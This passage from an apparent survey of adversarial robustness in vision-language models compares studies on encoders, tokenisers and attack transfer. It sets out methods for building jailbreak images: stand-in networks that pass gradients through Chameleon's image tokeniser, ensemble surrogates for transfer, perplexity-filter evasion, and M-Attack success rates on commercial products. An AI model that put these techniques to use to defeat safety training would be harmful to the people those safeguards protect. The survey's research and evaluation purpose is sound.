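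|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 116.4 | 94.2 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 87.1 |
| SigLIP | 118.7 | 94.1 | 20.5 | 7.3 | 59.7 |
| DINOv2 | 104.8 | 81.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | 101.6 | 69.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

SigLIP leads CLIP by 7 points under PGD but by only 1 point under Auto-PGD, which cuts both models' clean scores by about 94%. Most of SigLIP's lead under PGD therefore arose because PGD is the weaker attack. At half the budget, CLIP leads by 27 points.

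The two right-hand columns also show that scores near zero hide differences between encoders. At 8/255 all four encoders look about equally vulnerable, but at 4/255 the models with CLIP and SigLIP still write usable captions, while the other two already fail. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that CLIP and SigLIP benefit from training on a much wider range of images, though they note that the benefit shrinks as the attack gets stronger.

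Sampling error also matters when the gaps are this small. On VQAv2, SigLIP leads CLIP by 30.4 to 27.6 under Auto-PGD. If each of the 1,000 answers is either right or wrong, a score near 28 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 2 points. Both models answered the same questions, which probably reduces the error somewhat, but a 2.8-point lead is still weak evidence of a real difference.

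### Higher resolution

The same researchers compared both web-trained encoders with higher-resolution versions. Under Auto-PGD, CLIP's COCO score rose from 6.3 at 224 pixels to 12.5 at 336, while SigLIP's fell from 7.3 at 224 pixels to 6.9 at 384. The larger input helped CLIP on five of the six tasks and SigLIP on three. At 4/255, the larger input sharply lowered both COCO scores, CLIP's from 87.1 to 30.2 and SigLIP's from 59.7 to 12.5.

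CLIP's gain in robustness at higher resolution, seen at 8/255, is harder to explain than a loss would be, and there is reason to doubt it. An attacker who perturbs the encoder's input directly can change 2.25 times as many values in a 336-pixel square as in a 224-pixel one, with the same limit on each.

Any perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the best attack at 8/255 must lower the score at least as much as the best attack at 4/255. Yet the 336-pixel CLIP model scored 18.5 on COCO under PGD at 4/255 and 22.8 at 8/255. On VizWiz, its scores under Auto-PGD at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 were 22.9, 9.3 and 27.5. In some cases, the attacks on this model evidently found perturbations much weaker than the worst possible one, so a higher score may mean only that the attack was less effective.

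In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built their own LLaVA-1.5 from the 336-pixel CLIP encoder and Vicuna 7B and tested it on 500 images per task. It scored 6.3 on COCO under 100 steps of Auto-PGD. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured twice that score for nominally the same model, and the same score for the 224-pixel version. The two groups' scores for the 336-pixel model therefore differ by as much as the supposed effect of resolution.

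Malik and colleagues also ran a stronger, multi-stage attack. It uses Auto-PGD against several of the accepted captions or answers, sets aside the images on which the model already fails, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision. This lowered the COCO score from 6.3 to 1.6 and the scores on all four question sets to 0. An attack that pushes the model away from only one accepted answer may still let it give another, which could be why the simpler attack left a score of 26.3 on VQAv2.

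Their results also raise doubts about the 224-pixel CLIP model's very high score of 87.1 at 4/255. On another version of their 336-pixel model, an Auto-PGD attack with a budget of only 2/255 lowered the COCO score to 20.6. Either the smaller input is far harder to attack, or the attack used to get 87.1 was poor. The reversal between CLIP and SigLIP at 4/255 depends on the same score.

### A larger language model

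To test the effect of language model size, Bhagwatkar and colleagues kept the 336-pixel CLIP encoder and replaced the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna with the 13-billion-parameter version. Under Auto-PGD, the larger model did worse on three tasks and better on three. Any score under attack is only an upper limit on the model's worst-case score, so the table also gives the lowest score under FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD.

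| Task | 7B, Auto-PGD | 13B, Auto-PGD | 7B, lowest of three attacks | 13B, lowest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.5 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Flickr30k | 7.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| OK-VQA | 15.7 | 23.1 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| TextVQA | 8.1 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| VizWiz | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| VQAv2 | 26.7 | 33.6 | 26.7 | 33.6 |

The larger model's gain of more than 7 points on OK-VQA disappears because PGD was the stronger attack on that dataset. Only the gain on VQAv2 is still sizeable, and the larger model was also 5.4 points better on VQAv2 without any attack.

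A change in the training method can produce a gain of the same size. Malik and colleagues trained their CLIP model once by updating all of the language model's weights and once with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead. The two versions scored 33.8 and 26.3 on VQAv2 under Auto-PGD, though their clean scores were almost identical. The multi-stage attack reduced both to 0. The results of Bhagwatkar and colleagues at other budgets don't help, because nearly all the PGD and Auto-PGD scores printed for the 13-billion-parameter model at 4/255 and 16/255 repeat figures printed for the smaller one.

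Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that a larger language model doesn't make a vision-language model more robust, and they suggest that the attack corrupts the image vectors before they reach the language model. Later work supports this explanation. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses gradients from the vision encoder alone, without running the language model, and still fools the full model.

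Malik and colleagues found further support by testing attack images on models that had different encoders but the same 7-billion-parameter language model. Images that cut the CLIP model's COCO score from 126.5 to 2.0 left the model with the AdvXL-H encoder at 108.4, the same as its clean score. Images built to fool the AdvXL-H model also did little to the CLIP model, which still scored 111.8. AdvXL-H's adversarial training (training on attacked images) might explain the first result, but it doesn't explain the second, because the CLIP model is fragile. Sharing a language model was not enough to make the attacks carry over in either direction.

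They also trained the connector and language model on attacked images, keeping CLIP's weights fixed, to see whether the rest of the model could compensate for a fragile encoder. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored almost zero under the multi-stage attack. When the encoder was already robust, the same training raised the average score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 on captions and from 25.9 to 30.2 on questions.

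The evidence on size itself comes from only two versions of Vicuna, the larger less than twice the size of the smaller. It also covers only attacks that make the model misread an image, and the language model could matter much more in a jailbreak.

### Two encoders in one model

Some developers give a model two vision encoders, partly because the two capture different visual information. Bhagwatkar and colleagues paired DINOv2 with the 336-pixel CLIP encoder in one model and with the 384-pixel SigLIP encoder in another. They used Auto-PGD to perturb only the copy of the image sent to DINOv2. The attack still cut the COCO score from 113.8 to 6.0 with CLIP and from 125.9 to 25.2 with SigLIP.

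The experiment shows that the model can fail even when one encoder receives a clean image. It doesn't measure how well a real attack would work, because an outside attacker uploads one file, which normally goes to both encoders. A real attack image would disturb the second encoder too, but it would have to survive two resizing steps and work on both networks at once.

Malik and colleagues attacked models with other pairs and found that each was about as weak as its weaker member. They tested CLIP, AdvXL-H, its larger sibling AdvXL-G, and FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images. Their COCO scores were:

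| Encoders | No attack | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 8.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 72.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 49.3 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 77.1 |

They take this to mean that the least robust encoder limits the robustness of the whole model. But in each uneven pair, the less robust encoder also gave better captions on clean images, and the pair's clean score stayed close to that encoder's own. Ordinary training may simply have led the model to rely on whichever encoder gave better captions on clean images.

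The clean TextVQA scores reported by Bhagwatkar and colleagues fit this second explanation. TextVQA requires reading words in the picture, which the DINOv2 model does badly. It scored 10.4, compared with 36.7 for the model with 336-pixel CLIP and 55.1 for the one with 384-pixel SigLIP. The model combining DINOv2 and CLIP scored only 15.1, which suggests it made little use of CLIP, and attacking DINOv2 destroyed its captions. The model combining DINOv2 and SigLIP scored 50.5, so it was evidently using SigLIP, and it kept a fifth of its caption score under the same attack. If the difference is due to how much each model relies on DINOv2, developers might be able to train a model to depend on its more robust encoder, with some loss of clean performance.

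### The dispute over vision transformers

All four encoders in the 2024 comparison are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. They differ somewhat in size and patch width, but mainly in their training data and training method. A developer therefore can't use a gap in results between CLIP and DINOv2 to choose a network design. Researchers who study image classifiers faced the same problem in a long argument over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture.

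Several researchers had reported that transformers were clearly more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these studies often compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million parameters, with an 86-million-parameter transformer trained by a different procedure. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. ResNet-50 classified 76.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, and DeiT-S classified 76.8% correctly.

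Without adversarial training, DeiT-S seemed slightly more robust than ResNet-50. It kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, while ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. But the perturbation budget was only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. At 4/255 both models scored 0, so the test could no longer show which was more robust.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on attacked images. At 4/255, the transformer, DeiT-S, scored 35.5% and ResNet-50 scored 26.4%. ResNet-50 normally passes its internal numbers through ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and has a sharp corner there, while DeiT-S uses a smooth one, GELU. When they replaced ReLU with GELU, ResNet-50 also scored 35.5%. They attribute the improvement to smoother gradients during adversarial training.

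They describe this as adopting the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network. Strictly, the result shows that the original gap didn't come from the difference between filters and attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to mix information between patches.

Their second experiment shows more clearly how a difference in training can look like a difference in architecture. Under an attack that pastes four textured patches over at most 10% of the picture, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training picture into another, and ResNet-50 had not. When the researchers added CutMix to ResNet-50's training, its accuracy under attack rose to 49.1%, slightly above the transformer's.

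Even when both networks share a training procedure, the choice of procedure can determine which design appears stronger. In adversarial training, ResNet-50 failed to learn with the transformer's optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. The transformer did learn with ResNet-50's procedure, but its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, about the same as the original ResNet-50's 32.3%.

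Bai and colleagues found that better training couldn't remove one advantage of DeiT-S, its performance on naturally difficult or altered pictures with no attacker involved. They credited its attention mechanism. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) challenged this finding. It trained every network with the same procedure and gave convolutional networks larger filters, fewer activation and normalisation layers, and a first layer that cuts the picture into patches. The resulting network had no attention mechanism, yet it beat DeiT-S on all four of the paper's tests.

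Changing only the first layer of one network to use 16-pixel patches raised its accuracy on pictures with altered textures from 10.6% to 17.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 79.7% to 78.5%. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, also found no clear winner between the best networks of each type. Both results concern natural changes to pictures, so neither shows that larger patches protect against an attacker.

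### One encoder design with different training

The 2026 experiments of Malik and colleagues come closer to separating training from design in vision-language models. Four of their encoders have the same architecture, a vision transformer known as ViT-L/14, and they put each into the same LLaVA training procedure. These are the COCO scores:

| Encoder | Training | No attack | Auto-PGD | Multi-stage attack |
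|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captioned web images | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Sim-CLIP | CLIP, then attacked ImageNet pictures | 106.8 | 38.1 | 15.0 |
| FARE | CLIP, then attacked ImageNet pictures | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Attacked web images with captions | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |

These four encoders share the same architecture but differ by 75 points on COCO under Auto-PGD, compared with about 5 points for the four encoders in the 2024 study. Their scores also remain far apart under the stronger attack, so their ranking is much more reliable than the ranking of CLIP and SigLIP.

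The size of the encoder mattered much less. The encoder that Malik and colleagues call AdvXL-H has 632 million parameters and AdvXL-G has a billion, according to *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which used both in the LLaVA-1.5 procedure. In the 2026 tests, they scored 43.9 and 45.3 under the multi-stage attack. A final training step made more difference. AdvXL-H is AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger version of AdvXLCLIP-L, with additional adversarial training on ImageNet. That training lowered its score under the same attack from 57.2 to 43.9, and its clean score also fell.

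Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images with captions is the critical factor, and that large-scale training on images alone isn't enough. Their evidence for the second claim is thin. The encoder they cite, ViT-B/16, was trained without captions, but it is also much smaller than the others and was trained on less data (only ImageNet). To test the claim, they would need an encoder of similar size to the others with equally extensive adversarial training on images alone.

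They also adapted several robust classifiers to CLIP's vector space and attacked the adapted versions. The classifiers trained only on ImageNet did poorly, whether they were transformers or convolutional networks, and the two adversarially trained on web images did best. This agrees with the outcome of the older dispute, though the two best were also the largest.

Training plays a similar role in other recent work. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training from scratch on web-scale data instead of briefly fine-tuning an already trained CLIP. They report robustness gains of about 30% on captioning and 20% on question answering over earlier defences. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also compares LLaVA models whose CLIP encoders were fine-tuned differently.

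An encoder's advantage can carry over to another kind of vision-language model. OpenFlamingo has the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA-1.5, but it has a different language model and feeds in image information through additional attention layers. When Malik and colleagues tried different encoders in OpenFlamingo, AdvXLCLIP-L again did better than CLIP and FARE on every task. Their measure averages performance with and without an attack, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

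But the ranking can change with the attacker's goal. Malik and colleagues also used perturbed images to provoke toxic replies to about 1,200 harmful prompts. At a budget of 16/255, the CLIP model gave 573 toxic replies, the FARE model 274 and the AdvXLCLIP-L model 217. At 128/255, where the change to the picture is obvious, the FARE model gave 626, the CLIP model 541 and the AdvXLCLIP-L model 271. The researchers had trained their version of FARE with changes of at most 4/255.

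## Experiments on text and image tokenisers

Every vision-language model splits its prompt with a text tokeniser, and early-fusion models such as Chameleon also turn the image into codes. The clearest experiment on text tokenisers compares language models that differ only in their tokeniser. Researchers have mostly tested image tokenisers by attacking finished models, and the results depend heavily on whether the attack images went through the real tokeniser.

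### How two tokenisers split the same text

A tokeniser with "dogs" in its vocabulary encodes the word as one token, while a tokeniser without it may produce two, "dog" and "s". Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *TokSuite* to explain why the split matters. A model that receives two tokens can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine it with the plural ending, whereas a model that receives one has to learn "dogs" as a separate item. Tokenisers also differ in how they split numbers, with some splitting 1337 into 133 and 7 and others into four digits.

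Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a large collection of text. The algorithm starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split a new string, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

Two tokenisers can therefore split a word differently even if both vocabularies contain the pieces for either split. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) point out in *Adversarial Tokenization* that Llama 3 splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" would also be valid. A tokeniser with the same four entries but a different merge order could produce "peng" and "uin".

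Differences between tokenisers complicate attacks that researchers optimise token by token. Such an attack replaces one token at a time with another from the surrogate model's vocabulary and keeps the replacements that help. The attacker can send another model only the text that those tokens spell, and the target's tokeniser splits that text by its own rules. One token on the surrogate may become three on the target, or its last letters may join the beginning of the next word, so the target receives a different sequence from the one the attack was tuned on.

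Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, measured the vocabulary overlap between six tokenisers from models released in 2024 or earlier. For each ordered pair, they report the share of the first vocabulary that also appears in the second. The values average 49.0% but range from 9% to 100%, partly because the vocabularies differ so much in size.

The number of shared entries must be the same whichever vocabulary comes first, so the table can be checked against itself. For the ten pairs without Llama 2, the two directions agree to within rounding or very nearly so. For all five pairs with Llama 2, which has 32,000 entries, they don't:

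| Other tokeniser | Share of Llama 2's entries found in it | Shared entries implied | Share of its entries found in Llama 2 | Shared entries implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 60% | 19,200 | 11% | 16,700 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 54% | 17,300 | 14% | 14,000 |
| Gemini Pro | 85% | 27,200 | 9% | 23,000 |
| Llama 3 | 60% | 19,200 | 12% | 15,400 |
| Baichuan 2 | 46% | 14,700 | 10% | 12,600 |

The second count is 13 to 20% lower than the first, which is too large a difference to be explained by rounding. This may be because the code ignored leading spaces in Llama 2's entries, so two of them could match a single entry elsewhere. Correcting the error in either direction would move the average by less than two percentage points, but the individual Llama 2 figures are only approximate.

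According to the table, Llama 3's vocabulary contains practically every entry of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokeniser, plus about 28,000 others. The two tokenisers can split a text differently wherever one of those additional entries covers a longer piece of it, so even an exact overlap would not show how often two tokenisers split a text in the same way.

Geh and colleagues found that splitting the same text into different tokens can change a single model's safety behaviour. A safety filter may also tokenise text differently from the model it protects.

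### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

To isolate the effect of the tokeniser, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models from scratch, each with a different existing tokeniser. Comparing Llama 3 with Qwen 3 wouldn't isolate it, because those models also differ in architecture, training data and length of training. Each of the 14 models has Llama 3.2's architecture and about a billion parameters, not counting the token vectors. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Where two vocabularies share an entry, both models started with the same vector for it.

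The main test has 40 easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, which most of the models answered correctly. Native speakers translated the questions into the other four languages and wrote variations like those real users produce. Some variations contain misspellings or lack accents, and others replace the Latin letter "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. Separate questions cover arithmetic and science, with variations in LaTeX notation and text diagrams. There are about 5,000 items in all.

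The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

(accuracy on the original − accuracy on the variation) / accuracy on the original

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. These are the results for five of the tokenisers:

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary size | Average drop | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Typos and other noise, other languages | Decorative Unicode characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
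| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| XGLM | About 256,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 | About 128,000 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Aya | About 256,000 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

A larger vocabulary did not make a model more robust. TokenMonster had the smallest average drop of the 14 tokenisers, although its vocabulary comes entirely from English text and is an eighth of the size of Aya's. Many tokenisers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster treats them as the same word. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its advantage. However, the TokenMonster model was less accurate on the unaltered questions.

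ByT5 has no learned vocabulary and reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. A typo changes only a few bytes, but it can make a tokeniser with longer entries split the whole word differently. For example, after a spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count), Llama 3.2's tokeniser produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", so neither word survives as a unit. But bytes make sequences much longer, so ByT5's 100 billion training tokens held only about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 for the Gemma 2 tokeniser. The researchers also trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the difference in the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness.

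XGLM owes its good average to one category, decorative characters. Its tokeniser converts these to plain characters before splitting the text, so they barely affect the model, but the model can't output them either. Without that category, XGLM and Llama 3.2 would both have an average drop of 0.23, so XGLM's advantage comes from this conversion and not from its large vocabulary.

To test the effect of model size, the researchers trained models with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, all with Llama 3.2's tokeniser. The average drops were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The researchers conclude that the tokeniser matters more than size, but the largest model's improvement of 0.04 is as large as the gap between Llama 3.2's tokeniser and ByT5. Thirteen of the 14 tokenisers lie between 0.22 and 0.27, and only TokenMonster is clearly different from the rest.

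The design isolates the effect of the tokeniser as a whole but not of any one feature, because existing tokenisers differ in algorithm, vocabulary, cleaning rules and training text all at once. More importantly for adversarial testing, the native speakers wrote variations that users might type, whereas an attacker searches for the inputs that cause the worst performance. A tokeniser that handles typos well could still have a severe weakness that ordinary typos do not reveal. The 14 models also had no safety training and did not accept images. *TokSuite* shows that the tokeniser alone can change a robustness score, but its ranking of tokenisers may not hold under attack.

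### Chameleon and the blocked gradient

Models split an image into patches, and the patch size can cause failures. An image tokeniser adds a step that makes attacks harder to compute. Meta's Chameleon, for example, replaces each of the image's vectors with the nearest code, which leaves no usable gradient for an ordinary gradient attack.

In 2024, Rando and colleagues got around this by training a small network to imitate the replacement step. The network takes the vectors from just before the step and estimates what the language model would have received. Like the smooth stand-ins other attackers had used for rounding, it supplies a gradient.

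They trained two versions. The first predicts the vector that the language model would receive for the chosen code. Its output can be any vector, including one that lies between codes. The second predicts the probability that the tokeniser would choose each code, and the language model receives the average of the codes' vectors, weighted by those probabilities.

The researchers then built one jailbreak image for each of 80 harmful requests on the seven-billion-parameter Chameleon. They counted how many requests drew an unsafe reply, first with the stand-in still in place and then through the real tokeniser:

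| Images built with | Success with the stand-in in place | Success through the real tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stand-in | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Probability stand-in | 71.3% | 47.5% |

Without an attack, 2.5% of the replies were unsafe. The two stand-ins perform equally well in the first column, but in the second, the attack made with the direct stand-in fails completely, while the one made with the probability stand-in still works on 38 of the 80 requests. This is probably because the direct stand-in let the attack use vectors that match no code, and the real tokeniser moved each of them to the nearest code. The probability stand-in keeps the attack closer to inputs that the real model can receive.

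An attacker can upload an image to a deployed copy of Chameleon but can't replace its tokeniser, so only the second column describes that threat. Testing on an approximated pipeline can therefore greatly overstate an attack's success. Omitting the stand-in understates it, since a tester who saw an ordinary gradient attack make no progress and called the model robust would miss an attack that succeeds almost half the time.

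Even with a stand-in, a weak result may mean that the attack was badly tuned. When Rando and colleagues varied one setting that controls how evenly the second stand-in spreads its probabilities, the attack's success rate through the real tokeniser ranged from 0% to 47.5%.

The same distinction affects their comparison with text attacks. They report that images beat GCG, a standard attack that optimises text tokens, by 71.3% to 63.8%, with about a third of the computation. But GCG did better than images passed through the real tokeniser, which achieved 47.5%. This is the fairer comparison, because GCG selects real tokens and needs no stand-in.

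In their main result, a single image built using a separate set of requests produced unsafe replies to 72.5% of the 80 test requests. This result has a similar problem, because the image was made with the direct stand-in, whose images had all failed in the earlier test when passed through the real tokeniser.

Rando and colleagues also tested a defence called Circuit Breakers, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. They trained it only on text and then built new attacks on the protected model. GCG's success fell from 63.8% to 10.0%. Success with images fell from 70.0% to 3.8% for the direct stand-in and from 71.3% to 0% for the other, even with the stand-ins in place. A defence trained on text can therefore also make image attacks less successful, at least in a model that processes both as one sequence. A serious drawback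 is that the defence often made the model produce gibberish. The attacks kept their original objective, and one designed around the defence might succeed more often.

Filters that look for unnatural text would help less. Some measure perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to a sequence of tokens. GCG raised the average perplexity per token by 2.5, while the jailbreak images lowered it by more than 1 compared with ordinary images.

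Finally, the researchers tried the attacks on two other models. None of the jailbreak images worked on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon, but this result is hard to interpret. If the model's real tokeniser processed the images, those made with the direct stand-in would probably have failed for that reason alone, as they did on the model used to make them. On LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model, the success rate was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request in 80.

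Text attacks transferred better, with the best GCG string raising LLaVA-1.6's rate of unsafe replies from 8.8% to 41.3%. LLaVA-1.6 uses Llama 3 as its language model, and Llama 3's vocabulary differs from Chameleon's shared vocabulary of text and image tokens. Evidently, a change of tokeniser doesn't always stop a text attack. Gupta and colleagues had also found that some text suffixes worked across the vision-language models they tested.

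### Newer models with image codes

Chameleon is no longer the only open model that both reads and generates images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes several others. Emu3 and Show-o both predict image tokens much as a language model predicts words, but Show-o does so by filling in masked tokens. Janus-Pro has separate vision encoders for understanding images and for generating them, so a weakness in the part that generates images may not affect how the model reads an uploaded photograph.

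*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. The researchers attacked FuseLIP, a family of early-fusion models that turn pictures and text into vectors for search and classification, and UniTok-MLLM, which answers questions about pictures. UniTok-MLLM builds on Llama 2, so it isn't strictly an early-fusion model, but it does receive images as discrete codes. They did not attack Emu3, Show-o or Janus-Pro.

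For FuseLIP, the researchers replaced the code lookup with the identity function only when computing the gradient, so the scores don't have the flaw of Chameleon's first column. FuseLIP's average score on four classification and search tests fell from 77.3% to 4.0% at a budget of 2/255 and to 0.6% at 4/255. UniTok-MLLM's average on three sets of questions fell from 66.9% to 10.0% and 6.4% under a combination of attacks. The codes give neither model useful protection once the attacker has a workable gradient.

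FuseLIP's image codes were very unstable under attack, although a fixed list of codes might be expected to absorb small changes because many slightly different vectors share the same nearest code. Even attacks that failed to change the model's classification changed, on average, 125 or 126 of the image's 128 codes. The number of altered codes is therefore a poor indicator of whether an attack succeeded, perhaps because many of the replacement codes were nearly equivalent to the originals in their effect on the model.

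Bhagwatkar and colleagues also built an attack that takes less compute and needs only the tokeniser. It pushes the vectors away from their original values before the lookup, without using the codes, the language model or the correct answer. When larger changes to the image were allowed, it was often almost as effective against image classifiers as an attack on the whole system. In a few published examples, a targeted version moved the vectors towards those of a second picture, and UniTok-MLLM then described that picture instead of the one it had been given.

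They next retrained the tokeniser's encoder on attacked images and left the rest of UniTok-MLLM unchanged. Training with a budget of 8/255 raised the model's average score under 4/255 attacks from 6.4% to 39.4%, but lowered its score on clean images from 66.9% to 59.1%. This agrees with the results for adapter-based models, where a more robust encoder also protected the language model behind it. But neither this study nor the Chameleon study compares image codes with continuous vectors in otherwise identical models, so it is unclear whether either is inherently easier to attack.

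### Adding codes as a defence

Some researchers have added image codes to adapter-based models as a defence. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model similar to LLaVA-1.5 that replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,000 codes. A second list, of 128 codes, describes the image as a whole and helps the model to reject harmful pictures. The paper reports that the model resisted 100% of 520 harmful requests under ImgJP, a gradient attack that uses perturbed images, even with no limit on the perturbation. LLaVA-1.5 resisted 58.5% with the perturbation limited to 8/255 and 26.2% with no limit.

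Zhao and colleagues attribute Q-MLLM's resistance to the blocked gradient. The attack's loss stopped improving after about 250 steps on Q-MLLM but kept falling on LLaVA-1.5. Chameleon's tokeniser blocks the gradient in the same way, and a differentiable stand-in got around it. The main experiments on Q-MLLM include no attack with such a stand-in for the code lookup, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test gradient-free attacks.

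The 100% figure comes from an attack that had no gradient through the lookup. Zhao and colleagues approximated that gradient to train the codes, and the attacker they assume has full access to the model and could use the same approximation. Q-MLLM may still resist an attack that uses it, because a jailbreak requires more than a wrong answer and the attacker would be limited to 16,000 codes.

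## Attacks built on one model and tried on others

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker had the target's weights. Someone attacking a commercial product usually doesn't, so they have to build the image on an open model and rely on it transferring. How often it transfers depends heavily on what the image is meant to do. Jailbreak images almost never have, but images meant to make a model identify something that isn't there have worked on several commercial products, some far more often than others.

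### Jailbreak images on more than 40 open models

The main evidence on jailbreak images comes from Schaeffer et al., who tested more than 40 open models in 2024. Most belonged to the Prismatic suite of adapter-based models, and the researchers trained 18 more to cover newer language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma.

For each attack, the researchers looked for a single image that would make a model comply with any harmful request. They collected harmful requests with compliant replies, then adjusted the image to make those replies more probable. The paper mentions no limit on how much a pixel's value could change. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial language model from Anthropic, rated how harmful and how useful the replies were, and the researchers rescaled its ratings to 0–100%. They also measured cross-entropy, a loss that falls as a model gives the collected replies a higher probability.

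They attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model as the surrogate. Changing the starting image or the set of requests made no difference.

Attacking several surrogates together can improve transfer between image classifiers, so Schaeffer et al. also built one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. There seem to be so many ways to change an image that an attack can jailbreak eight models at once without finding a weakness that a ninth shares.

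### Close relatives of the attacked model

Schaeffer et al. then looked for targets similar enough to the surrogate for the attack to transfer. They used four Prismatic models with the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and connectors initialised with the same random weights. One was trained only on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the others on that data plus one or two more datasets. An image built on the model with the least data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model itself scored about 87.5%.

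Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. Schaeffer et al. built an attack image on a model after one epoch (one pass through its training data) and tried it on later checkpoints of the same model. It worked best at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs and less well at 2. At 3 epochs the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. They also report that chance variation between sampled replies can shift success rates by about 10 points, so the attack may have had no effect by then.

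An adversarial image built on a model trained in one stage did not transfer at all to its two-stage counterpart, although both models started from identical weights. One-stage training updates the connector and the language model together from the start, while two-stage training first updates the connector alone, with the language model's weights fixed, and then updates both.

These experiments covered nine closely related models. For each one, the researchers built an image using the other eight as surrogates, and the target's score came close to the maximum in every case except the two-stage model. For the other targets, the attack worked better with two surrogates than with one, and better still with eight.

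An outside attacker could rarely assemble such a group of surrogates. When the target was the 1.5-epoch checkpoint, for example, the surrogates included checkpoints of the same model at 1.25 and 2 epochs. The result is more relevant to a product whose developer has lightly fine-tuned a public model, because an attacker could obtain the original and train similar variants of it.

### Images that a product mistakes for something else

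In an embedding-matching attack, the attacker alters one picture slightly so that surrogate encoders produce nearly the same vectors for it as for a second picture. If the attack transfers, a product shown the altered picture will describe the second one. The surrogates can be encoders alone, without a connector or language model.

M-Attack has the highest reported rates in this group. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on eight commercial models, using 100 photographs and three versions of CLIP as surrogates. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual 8/255.

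They scored the attack in two ways. First, the product described both the altered image and the target picture it was meant to resemble, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. Second, people labelled each target picture with several keywords, and GPT-4o checked how many appeared in the product's description of the altered image.

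| Target | Similarity above 0.3 | At least half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 59% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |
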